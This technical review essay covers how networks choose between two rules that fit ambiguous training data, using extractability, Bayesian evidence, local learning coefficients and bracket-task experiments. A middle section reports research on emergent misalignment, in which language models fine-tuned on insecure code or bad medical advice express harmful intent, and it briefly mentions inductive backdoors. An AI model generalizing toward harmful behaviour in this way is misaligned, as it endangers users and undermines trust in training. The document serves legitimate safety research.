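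The memorizing threshold here grows in proportion to the number of urns, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found that the switching time grows faster than proportionally. The results are compatible because the threshold is measured in distinct sequences available for training, and the switching time is measured in training steps.

| | Coloured digits | Posterior odds for in-context learning | Derived thresholds for urns |
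|---|---|---|---|
| Information used | Learning curves for each cue alone, and held-out losses | Compressed code sizes and the predictors' losses | Numbers of urns, colours and balls |
| Fitted to the networks being predicted | Nothing | Three numbers per setting | Nothing |
| Prediction | Training set size at which the network changes cue | Outputs throughout most of training | Training set sizes at which each predictor appears |
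| Test inputs | Images with one cue shuffled | New sequences from training tasks | Sequences from training urns and new urns |

The coloured-digit study is therefore closer to a true forecast than the posterior-odds study, although the posterior-odds study matches behaviour in much more detail. The 20% of combinations that Wurgaft and colleagues held out come from the same grid of training runs as the ones they fitted, so predicting them may require little more than interpolation. Their formula can't predict a switching time for a new architecture until someone has trained enough networks to estimate α, β and γ. The fitted β fell as networks became wider, which matches the observation that wider networks memorized more, but the theory didn't predict the value of β beforehand.

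The difference comes largely from how the studies measure complexity. Marty and colleagues measure it with the same kind of network whose behaviour they want to predict, so their measure already reflects the architecture's inductive biases. The length of compressed code doesn't include those biases, so the fitted exponent and the factor of five have to correct for them. But compressing code requires only a program for each rule, while measuring a learning curve requires training data in which the rule can be learned separately from competing rules.

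## Fine-tuned language models and features that are easier to extract

The networks in the coloured-digit and urn experiments started from random weights. Developers rarely train a language model for a particular task this way. They first *pre-train* it to predict text, then *fine-tune* it by continuing the training on a smaller dataset for that task. Pre-training changes which rules are simple for the model, so a forecast has to begin from the pre-trained weights.

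In the earlier example with 20 switches, "go right" needed five particular settings and "get the coin" needed eight, so the odds were 8 to 1 for "go right". Suppose pre-training has already set one of the five switches and six of the eight correctly. "Go right" now needs four more settings and "get the coin" only two, so the prior volumes become 1/16 and 1/4, and the odds are 4 to 1 for "get the coin". The posterior from pre-training has become the prior for fine-tuning. Pre-training could just as easily have moved the odds further toward "go right".

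### Measuring extractability

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) began with the shared-word shortcut that the HANS sentences detect in BERT. A fine-tuned BERT would infer "the judge followed the lawyer" from "the lawyer followed the judge". The model relied on this shortcut even though 10% of the training examples with overlapping words contradicted it, and even though other researchers could read a better feature, who did what to whom, from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy.

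They call a feature the *target* if it always predicts the label, and *spurious* if it often occurs with the target in training but need not elsewhere. The intended rule uses the target feature, and the proxy rule uses the spurious one. In these experiments, most training examples have both features or neither. The rest, called *counterexamples*, have only the spurious feature, so no training example has the target feature alone.

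The *extractability* of a feature is how easily a classifier built on the pre-trained model learns to detect it. Lovering and colleagues train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts whether the feature is present, and use its prequential code length as the feature's minimum description length, or MDL. A low MDL means the feature is easy to extract. *Relative extractability* compares the two features:

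relative extractability = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

A value above 1 means the target is easier to extract. These probes adjust all of the pre-trained weights, which many probes leave fixed, so each measurement is a series of small fine-tuning runs.

### How many counterexamples a model needs

The first test trained a small recurrent network, with no pre-training, to classify sequences of ten symbols. The spurious feature was always the presence of the symbol 2. When the target was the presence of the symbol 1, both features had an MDL of less than half a kilobit, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first and last symbols matched, the target's MDL was 398 kilobits, and the network still relied on the spurious feature even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

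Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels with no model takes only 200 kilobits, so the 398 figure can't be the length of the shortest description. Lovering and colleagues explain that probes trained on the small early blocks overfit and then made confident mistakes. The figure is better read as a measure of how badly this kind of network learns the feature from few examples.

They then fine-tuned four pre-trained language models, and a simpler network built on fixed word vectors, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the target feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing the verb to "wounds" leaves only the spurious feature.

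For each of 20 such pairs of features, the researchers started with 2,000 training examples, varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50%, and recorded the smallest share at which the model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.50 for GPT-2 and −0.58 for the word-vector network.

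The runs without counterexamples are the most relevant here because their training data fit the target and the spurious feature equally well. In these runs, the models tended to use the target when it was easier to extract than the spurious feature. This supports using description length to predict the outcome of ambiguous training, at least for short sentences generated from templates.

Lovering and colleagues found that the ratio of the two description lengths and the difference between them both correlated with the share of counterexamples needed, so their experiments don't settle which measure is right. In a two-part code, the difference should matter rather than the ratio. Suppose each counterexample costs the proxy rule 7 bits. If the spurious feature takes 50 bits and the target takes 100, about 7 counterexamples make up the difference, or 0.4% of 2,000 examples. If they take 500 and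 1,000 bits, the ratio is the same, but it takes about 71 counterexamples, or 3.6%.

They also caution that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by training a model on an intermediate task that makes the target easier to extract, then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples.

The method also has the same practical drawback as the coloured-digit forecast. Measuring the target's MDL in the language tasks required counterexamples, and a developer who had them could simply train on them.

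### Scoring a representation by its marginal likelihood

Code length from trained probes is a stand-in for Bayesian evidence. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) estimate the evidence itself. They treat a representation (the vectors that a pre-trained model produces for words or sentences) and a type of probe as a single model. To calculate the evidence, they keep the representation fixed and average over only the probe's weights. They try linear probes and small neural networks, tune the penalty on large weights, and use the highest evidence they find as their measure of the representation's inductive bias for the task.

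This solved a known problem with probing. In some earlier studies, probes on random vectors had been as accurate as probes on trained representations, which shouldn't happen if accuracy measures what a representation encodes. Across 28 language tasks, Immer and colleagues never found higher evidence for random vectors than for pre-trained ones. They also found that the more sophisticated model isn't always the better starting point. FastText (an older method that builds word vectors from fragments of words) had higher evidence than BERT for identifying a verb's tense and for every word-level task in Turkish.

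However, the score compares whole representations rather than individual features. Immer and colleagues explain that Lovering's group labels one feature as spurious and another as relevant, while their own method adds up the contributions of all the features in a representation. When the labels are ambiguous, the total therefore doesn't show which feature contributes more, and the evidence for a whole network has the same limit.

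A developer could adapt the method by labeling the same varied set of sentences twice, once by each feature, and comparing the evidence for the two labelings under the same pre-trained model. This would be a Bayesian version of relative extractability. It would still leave out how fine-tuning changes the representation, and it would have the weaknesses of the Laplace approximation.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

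Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of supplying correct labels. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in this setting with GPT-2, a small model by current standards. Each prompt was the start of a film review, which GPT-2 continued. A second model scored how positive the text was. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt had the target feature and negative text if it didn't. Unlike an agent in a game environment, GPT-2 couldn't affect which prompts it would see next, so the researchers kept control of the mixture.

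They planted the features by changing the beginning of the prompt. The table covers the six sentiment tasks, with each MDL averaged over five runs.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(spurious) | MDL(target) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening hyphen | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
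| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| Dollar sign, placed second | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 |
| Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 |
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

With no counterexamples in training, the average reward on prompts with only one of the two features rose with relative extractability. For the most extractable targets, rewards on spurious-only prompts were high regardless of the share of counterexamples. Among the harder targets, high rewards on these prompts required a share of 0.01 for "film", 0.05 for the rating and 0.5 for the number of spaces. This is the order the hypothesis predicts, although "film" and the rating have nearly the same relative extractability, given an uncertainty of about 0.05 in each.

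The figure of 0.5 for the number of spaces is doubtful evidence that the model learned the target. At that share, half the training prompts are counterexamples, a quarter have neither feature and a quarter have both. A model that always writes negative text is therefore right on three quarters of the prompts, including every counterexample. In this task, Cruz and colleagues saw the reward drop sharply on prompts with both features, and they suggest that the model learned to act as if the target were never present.

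Results on target-only prompts were mixed. More counterexamples helped in the rating task, and with the opening hyphen the model earned a high reward without any counterexamples. In most of the other tasks, counterexamples didn't reliably teach the model to respond to the target alone. One reason may be that every training prompt, counterexamples included, also fits a third rule, which is to write positive text only if both features are present. A model that follows this rule gets every target-only prompt wrong.

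The same gap affects the earlier language experiments. Lovering and colleagues found target-only sentences hard to generate, so their test sets had none. Those tests would not have distinguished a model that required both features from one that used the target alone.

Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that training hadn't converged to a good policy. They argue that developers would discard such models too. That is reasonable, but it limits the findings to runs that passed this filter. A model that always writes negative text would also pass, since negative text is the right response to prompts with neither feature.

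A second set of tasks, which rewarded the model according to toxicity, gave similar results, and so did a larger version of GPT-2. Because of hardware limits, the researchers reused the smaller model's description lengths for the larger one. The results support the hypothesis in each of these settings, but all of them involve only one planted spurious feature at a time.

### Narrow and broad misalignment

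More recent work studies a second rule that nobody planted. Fine-tuning a language model to write code with hidden security flaws can lead it to say, in conversations unrelated to code, that it wants to harm people. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), in the 2025 experiment where researchers discovered the effect, 20% of sampled answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

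Both a narrow rule, "write flawed code", and a broad rule, "behave harmfully", fit a dataset of flawed code. Here the narrow rule corresponds to the intended rule, and the broad rule to the proxy. The dataset has no discriminating inputs, which would be questions about topics other than code.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared the two solutions directly, using bad medical advice instead of code. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When they added good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned, even when only a sixth of the dataset was bad medical advice. Diluting the bad advice 12 to 1 removed the broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than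 5% of the time.

To get a narrow solution, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grew with the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' responses to non-medical questions. This produced models that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weak penalty, some models seemed narrowly misaligned but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made.

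They trained a narrow and a broad version with each of three kinds of small add-on to the model, the simplest being a single vector added to its internal activations. They then compared the versions in three ways:

- **Efficiency** is how low a loss the add-on reaches on the medical data for a given size, where size is the norm of its weights. The broad solution reached a lower loss with a smaller norm.
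- **Stability under noise** is how slowly that loss rises when noise replaces part of the weights. With weights x, noise y at right angles to them and a noise level ε, the altered weights are √(1 − ε²)x + εy. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster at every noise level.
- **Stability under further training** is whether the solution persists once the penalty is gone. The narrow solution turned back into the broad one.

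### Why efficiency and stability fall short of evidence

These measures favour the broad rule for reasons that a Bayesian would recognise, but Turner and colleagues computed no marginal likelihood. Suppose the prior on the add-on's weights v is a Gaussian centred on zero, so that the most probable model before fine-tuning is the original one. The logarithm of the posterior density at v is then, up to a constant,

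−nL(v) − ‖v‖²/(2σ²)

where n is the number of training examples, L the average loss and σ the width of the prior. The broad solution has a lower loss and a smaller norm, so both terms favour it. But this gives the height of the posterior at two points, and evidence also depends on the volume around them.

The noise test provides some information about that volume, but it measures a form of sharpness, and sharpness and volume can rank two solutions differently. The third test measures training behavior, not evidence. If the narrow solution drifts away as soon as the penalty is removed, it probably isn't a local minimum of the training loss. It would then have no local learning coefficient, and the formula for comparing two minima wouldn't apply.

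The ranking also depends on whether the prior penalizes changes in the weights or changes in the responses. Penalizing weight changes favours the broad solution, which has a smaller norm. Penalizing response changes favours the narrow solution, because the broad solution's responses have about twice the KL divergence from the original model's on both general and medical questions. Neither prior is obviously the right one for gradient descent.

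It is also unclear why the losses differ, since both rules seem to fit the medical data. In the discussion below the post, readers and one of the researchers suggest that a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and that its loss rises slightly whenever it gives "medical" a probability below 1. If that probability were always 95%, the added loss would be −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, per example. Over 6,000 examples the total would be about 308 nats, which would outweigh most differences in prior volume. One reader objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions. Another pointed out that the narrow solution was trained with an extra penalty, which would tend to raise its loss on the medical data anyway. There might be a better narrow solution that this method didn't find.

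In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative solutions by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They hoped that one schedule would produce less broad misalignment at an equally low training loss, but none did so to a meaningful degree. Across most datasets and models, a lower training loss went with more misalignment. This fits the idea that ordinary fine-tuning leads to the broad rule. However, changing the learning rate is a limited way to search for alternatives, and the researchers acknowledge that the runs may all have ended in the same minimum.

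The same study comes closest to a forecast from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations on each evaluation question before the narrow fine-tuning, and used them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variance. However, they trained the predictor on scores obtained after fine-tuning, so it can't replace a first run. They also note that the starting model doesn't fully determine the outcome, because different narrow datasets had different effects on the same questions.

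### A broad rule that pre-training makes available

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers evidence that "behave harmfully" is easy for a model to learn because pre-training and earlier fine-tuning have already formed most of the internal representation behind it. The study examined a model that had not yet undergone narrow fine-tuning and found a small set of directions in its activations that four unrelated kinds of harmful data had in common. Removing these directions from the activations during narrow fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the model without this fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Because these results come from interventions, they support a causal claim that the correlations reported by Lovering's group could not.

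*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and adjusting single features could induce misalignment or largely undo it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) adds that misalignment spreads further between tasks that the aligned model had learned well. This resembles extractability, in that a rule spreads most easily through structure the model already has. The link to extractability is an interpretation, because none of these studies measured the description length of the narrow and broad rules.

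Broad misalignment after fine-tuning is also less uniform than early reports implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because of response length. With lengths equalized, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after fine-tuning on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, though less than after the most downvoted ones. Fine-tuning may therefore also weaken earlier safety training, a different process from learning a simple harmful rule. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one to help separate such effects, and describes the cause of the broad generalization as still contested.

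### Fine-tuning as an update over characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an explicitly Bayesian account. A language model learns from its pre-training text to simulate many kinds of people and characters, which they call *personas*. One more character, the Assistant, is the one that answers users. Pre-training leaves the model with a distribution over what the Assistant might be like. *The Persona Selection Model* treats each later training example, an input x with an output y, as evidence that raises the probability of the personas likely to respond to x with y:

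p(persona | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, persona) × p(persona)

Some invented numbers show how this could produce broad misalignment. Suppose the prior is 99% for a decent programmer, who writes insecure code 1% of the time, and 1% for a malicious one, who does so 90% of the time. After one insecure example, the malicious persona has a probability of 48%, and after two, nearly 99%. Suppose there is also a narrower persona, with a prior of one in 100,000, who writes insecure code 90% of the time but is otherwise harmless. The malicious persona's prior is 1,000 times as high, and it stays 1,000 times as probable however many insecure examples follow, because both personas write insecure code at the same rate.

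The account also explains why the framing of the code matters. If the prompt asks for insecure code, the decent programmer is as likely to write it as the malicious one, so the probabilities stay at 99% and 1%. Developers use this in *inoculation prompting*, where they change the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but that fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs derived from the same content did. This may fit the account too, because a document by someone else is weak evidence about the Assistant's character.

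These are explanations after the fact. As formally stated, the model assigns no numbers to the prior or the likelihoods, so it can't be used to calculate odds for a new dataset. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes language models that answer as if it were the 19th century after training on archaic bird names. The paper likewise distinguishes between explaining such a result and predicting it.

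*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits a Bayesian model to how examples of a persona in a prompt change a language model's behaviour. The Bayesian model predicts an S-shaped rise in the persona's probability, like the jump from 1% to 99% above. Adding a vector to the language model's activations works like a change in the prior and shifts the curve by a predictable amount. Neither the examples nor the vector changes the weights, so these results don't establish that gradient descent updates the same distribution in the same way.

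Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning does more than reweight a fixed list of characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) asked models to answer questionnaires in different roles. After harmful fine-tuning, their ratings were more extreme and less consistent for the same role, and in one large model the internal representations of different personas varied along fewer dimensions. Bayes' rule can shift probability between hypotheses, but it has no term for the hypotheses themselves becoming less distinct. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the resulting character will be. A developer could therefore correctly forecast a move towards a malicious persona and still not know how the model would respond to a particular question.

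## Trained networks that follow one of two known rules

Researchers have trained networks on strings of brackets to test whether changing the training data can steer a network towards one of two rules, and whether one can tell from a trained network's internals which rule it learned. These rules are exactly defined, unlike "behave harmfully", so it is easier to tell how closely a network follows them than to tell how closely a fine-tuned language model follows that instruction. The networks are also small enough that researchers can train hundreds of them.

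### The bracket task

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained transformers to label strings of brackets True or False. Two rules fit the training data:

- **Equal-Count** labels a string True if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones, in any order.
- **Nested** also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

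| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Training |
| `())))(` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Held-out test only |
| `))((` | True | False | Held-out test only |

The rules disagree only on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of training and used 1,000 of them as a test. They scored the test by the Nested rule, so a network that labels every string False gets 100%, and one that follows Equal-Count gets 0%. A developer who wants to find unmatched brackets in computer code would intend Nested, so Equal-Count is the proxy.

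The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero during training. The researchers trained 15 networks for each combination, 270 in total, with different starting weights and data orders. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings.

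### A third cluster

On the held-out strings, 66 networks scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers to individual strings and found a cluster for each rule, plus a third they hadn't planned for. The 18 networks in this third cluster scored about 55% because they classified held-out strings by the first symbol. They labelled `())(` True because it starts with an opening bracket, and labelled `))((` False.

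These networks must do something other than check the first symbol on ordinary strings, because half of the False strings in training also start with an opening bracket. Li and colleagues suggest that the first symbol is useful early in training, and that the network later learns to override it, but only on strings like those it has seen. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through the same stage. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Weight decay would tend to remove this leftover reliance on the first symbol.

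These 18 networks can also be described as consistently following a third rule, "true if the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening bracket". This rule fits every training string and matches the networks' answers on the held-out strings. A forecast that compared only Equal-Count with Nested would have missed it.

Many networks didn't follow any of these rules closely. Only 53% reached a score of at most 20% or at least 80% and stayed there for the rest of training, and only three labelled every held-out string False. Three-layer networks varied the most. Odds for two rules are of limited use in predicting the behavior of a network that ends up halfway between them.

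### Weight decay and depth

One-layer networks never learned Nested. Two-layer networks strongly tended to learn it, and three-layer networks could learn either rule. The number of attention heads made no significant difference, but the starting weights and the data order both did. Changing only one of them sometimes moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.

Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards Equal-Count, but two-layer networks towards Nested. At the strongest setting, every two-layer network learned Nested. If weight decay favours simple solutions, neither rule is simpler for all of these networks. Equal-Count is simpler in words, since Nested is Equal-Count with a further condition, but that didn't predict what the two-layer networks learned. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, and all of them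 scored above 60%.

The result fits Murfet's point that a rule's local learning coefficient (LLC) measures its complexity only for a particular model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* raises the possibility that the LLC depends much less on the model in real neural networks, but the bracket networks are evidence against that, at least for small transformers. The prediction that training will find the simpler rule therefore can't be used until someone measures simplicity in the architecture in question. But weight decay also changes the path training takes, so its effects may not come from simplicity alone.

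### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

Nobody can directly measure how the volume of good weights shrinks in a large network, so researchers estimate the LLC by disturbing the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises. They sample weights w near the trained weights w* from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and calculate

estimated LLC = nβ × [average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*)]

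Here L is the training loss, nβ sets how strongly the samples are weighted towards low loss, and γ sets how strongly they are pulled back towards w*.

This works because the average rise in loss depends on how quickly volume grows with loss. If the volume of weights whose loss is within t of the lowest is proportional to t^λ, then, ignoring the pull, the probability density of a rise of t is proportional to t^(λ−1) × e^(−nβt). This distribution has mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average rise by nβ gives λ. With nβ = 100, for example, a loss of w₁² + w₂² rises by 0.01 on average, which gives an LLC of 1, while a loss of w⁴ rises by 0.0025, which gives an LLC of 1/4.

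The usual sampler is *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), a version of Langevin dynamics that uses small batches:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples.
3. Take a small step downhill and back towards w*, then add random noise to every weight.
4. Repeat thousands of times, discard the early samples and average the loss over the rest.

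In symbols, with step size s, each step changes the weights by

Δw = −(s/2) × [nβ × (gradient of the batch loss) + γ(w − w*)] + noise of variance s

The answer depends on the settings. The last column gives the values that Wang and Murfet used for bracket networks.

| Setting | If too low | If too high | Bracket networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size s | The samples don't spread far enough, so the estimate is too low | The sampler becomes unstable, so the estimate is too high or fails | 0.000003 |
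| Pull γ | The samples can drift to a better solution, which makes the estimate negative | The pull hides the shape of the loss | 500 |
| Samples per run | The loss is still rising, so the estimate is too low | The extra samples waste computation | 5,000 |

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports negative estimates of this kind from runs that dropped into a different solution. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a common practice of choosing the step size by trying many values and looking for a range where the estimate stays level.

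The theory recommends setting nβ to n/ln n, or about 16,000 for the 200,000 distinct training strings in the bracket task. Wang and Murfet used 100. If the loss in some direction rises as c times the squared distance, the loss contributes 100c times the squared distance to the exponent, and the pull contributes 250 times the squared distance. Directions with c well below 2.5 therefore add almost nothing to the estimate. The estimate is better understood as the network's sensitivity at one chosen scale than as the exponent in Watanabe's theorem. It can still be useful for comparing networks measured with the same settings, but not for comparing numbers across studies, because their settings can differ. The in-context regression study, for example, used a γ of 0.01.

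### How reliable the estimates are

Nothing guarantees that the sampler works on neural networks. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the standard proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and that even deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by matrices, exceed it. Using small batches also removes the theoretical guarantee that the estimates are unbiased for large n, although *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* reports that SGLD agreed with a standard sampler on a small network.

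The best evidence for the method comes from deep linear networks, because mathematicians have worked out their exact learning coefficients. *The Local Learning Coefficient* reports accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that SGLD could get the right answer on average, but only at step sizes where many runs diverged. At other step sizes, it can give plausible but wrong values without obvious warning. Samplers that adapt the step size to each weight were more accurate and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly.

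They found that SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions, where the most weights can vary freely, but was accurate at more typical ones. If one rule's solution is much more degenerate than the other's, the estimated gap between their LLCs could be wrong even if both estimates use the same settings.

### Susceptibilities

Wang and Murfet used the sampled weights to choose new training data. A *susceptibility* measures how an average over those weights would respond if one training example became slightly more common. For a string x, it is

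χ(x) = −Cov[L(w) − L(w*), ℓ(x, w) − L(w)]

where ℓ(x, w) is the loss on that string and the covariance is taken over the sampled weights. A single set of samples gives a susceptibility for every string, without any retraining. Wang and Murfet treat a positive value as a prediction that more copies of the string will raise the solution's LLC.

According to the free energy formula, raising one solution's LLC shifts the posterior towards the other. Steering training towards Nested therefore means finding strings with a high susceptibility in Equal-Count networks and a low one in Nested networks, and steering towards Equal-Count means finding the opposite. The best change in each string's weight is proportional to the difference between its two susceptibilities, if the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equal in overall size.

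They measured 1,024 training strings in 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They then averaged the susceptibilities over the three networks with the highest scores on the held-out strings (0.915, 0.914 and 0.911) and the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0.000). Two kinds of string stood out:

- **"Almost nested"** strings would be properly nested without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(()())))`. They had a high susceptibility in Nested networks, so adding them should favour Equal-Count.
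- **"Almost equal"** strings have two more of one bracket than of the other, and closing brackets tend to be ahead for most of the string, as in `))()`. They had a high susceptibility in Equal-Count networks, so adding them should favour Nested.

Both rules label all of these strings False, so adding them leaves the training data as ambiguous as before.

### Retraining on the chosen strings

Wang and Murfet made one new dataset for each kind of string. They replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 False training strings with "almost nested" ones in the first dataset, and 67,100 with "almost equal" ones in the second. They then trained 100 networks on each new dataset and 100 on the original.

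| Training data | Predicted effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy under Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | Rises for Nested | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | Rises for Equal-Count | Fell for both, and much more for Nested | 0.497 |

The first intervention raised the LLC where it was meant to, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, even though no string in the new dataset distinguishes between the two rules.

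The second intervention moved behaviour in the intended direction, but it made Nested simpler instead of making Equal-Count more complex as planned. The gap between the two LLCs still moved in favour of Nested, so the measured LLCs fit the change in behaviour, even though the susceptibilities had predicted the wrong changes in them.

Wang and Murfet suggest that the intervention may have been too large, since susceptibilities describe infinitesimal changes and this one replaced about two thirds of the False strings. The formula may also contribute to the problem, because it holds the loss fixed while the weights respond, whereas an LLC measured on the new data uses the new loss. Suppose a model has one weight w, an average loss of w² and a string with a loss of 3w². More copies of that string make the average loss steeper and keep the sampled weights closer to zero, so the susceptibility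 is negative. But the LLC under the new loss is still 1/2, because the steeper loss exactly offsets the narrower spread of weights. A susceptibility can therefore predict a change in the LLC that doesn't happen.

The score of 0.497 may also partly reflect networks using the first symbol instead of checking the nesting. Wang and Murfet's procedure for generating "almost equal" strings requires that, at every point in the string, closing brackets have been in the lead for at least as many steps as opening brackets. Every such string must therefore start with a closing bracket. That makes the first symbol a very good clue in the new dataset, and a network that relied on it would score about 55% on the held-out strings. Li and colleagues saw this behaviour only in one-layer networks without weight decay, so it may not explain much of the increase. Ruling it out could be possible with the networks'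 answers to individual strings, but not with the mean score alone.

### Whether the LLC forecasts the split

These experiments test the direction of a change, not the original split between the rules. Wang and Murfet did not use the LLCs on the original data to predict the mean score of 0.310, and the free energy formula would have trouble doing so. If the losses are equal and we ignore the formula's bounded terms, an LLC gap of 1 with 200,000 strings gives odds of 200,000 to 1. A split of about 70 to 30 would need a gap of only 0.07. Either the two LLCs are almost identical, or the bounded terms happen to cancel the gap, or training doesn't choose between the rules as the posterior would. Noisy sampling is unlikely to settle which explanation is right, because that would require measuring an LLC difference of a few hundredths.

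Getting both directions right is also modest evidence, since guessing would do so a quarter of the time. The first effect is large enough that luck is unlikely to explain it, but someone who understood the rules might have chosen similar strings by hand. An "almost nested" string has no misplaced bracket until the end, so checking the order hardly helps to identify it. In an "almost equal" string, the order is wrong from the first symbol, while the counts are nearly right. Wang and Murfet didn't include a comparison group of strings chosen by this reasoning, so it isn't clear how much the susceptibilities added.

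The method also needed networks of both types to start with. Wang and Murfet identified them by their scores on the held-out strings, so the method, like the coloured-digit forecast, relies on inputs that distinguish the two rules. It would be more useful if strings chosen with small networks also steered larger ones, or if a developer could recognise the two types of network without knowing the right answers.

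Researchers have used susceptibilities to choose training data in two other settings, though neither involved rival rules. In a language model with three million weights, Wang and Murfet identified the tokens most closely linked to *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated phrase by copying what followed it earlier. Ignoring those tokens in training almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and weighting them more heavily made the heads form sooner. Measuring enough susceptibilities for this took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer to generate grids in which a path of occupied squares connects the bottom to the top. Susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would make this requirement easier to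 learn, and networks retrained on more of these grids learned it faster.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues tried to predict an already trained network's answers on the held-out strings from its internals on ordinary ones. An attention head determines how much each position in a string draws on every other position. These networks give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers looked at which positions each head attends to from that marker.

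They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. In `())))(`, the last four positions are violations. A head is *hierarchical* if its attention cleanly separates violations from other positions, in either direction, on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contain both. An Equal-Count network has no obvious need to track violations, so such a head suggests the network learned Nested.

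Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the held-out strings. However, only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had such a head, so lacking one is much weaker evidence about a network's score than having one.

The table compares this test with two other predictors. It gives the probability that each predictor ranks a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

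| Predictor | New networks with familiar settings | New combinations of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings alone were the best predictor when the researchers had already seen how networks with those settings behaved. For a new combination of settings they were almost useless, while the attention patterns still had some predictive value. Using the hierarchical head as a predictor requires someone to have thought of the Nested rule. The general statistics can be used without knowing the rule, but they require a collection of similar networks whose behaviour is already known.

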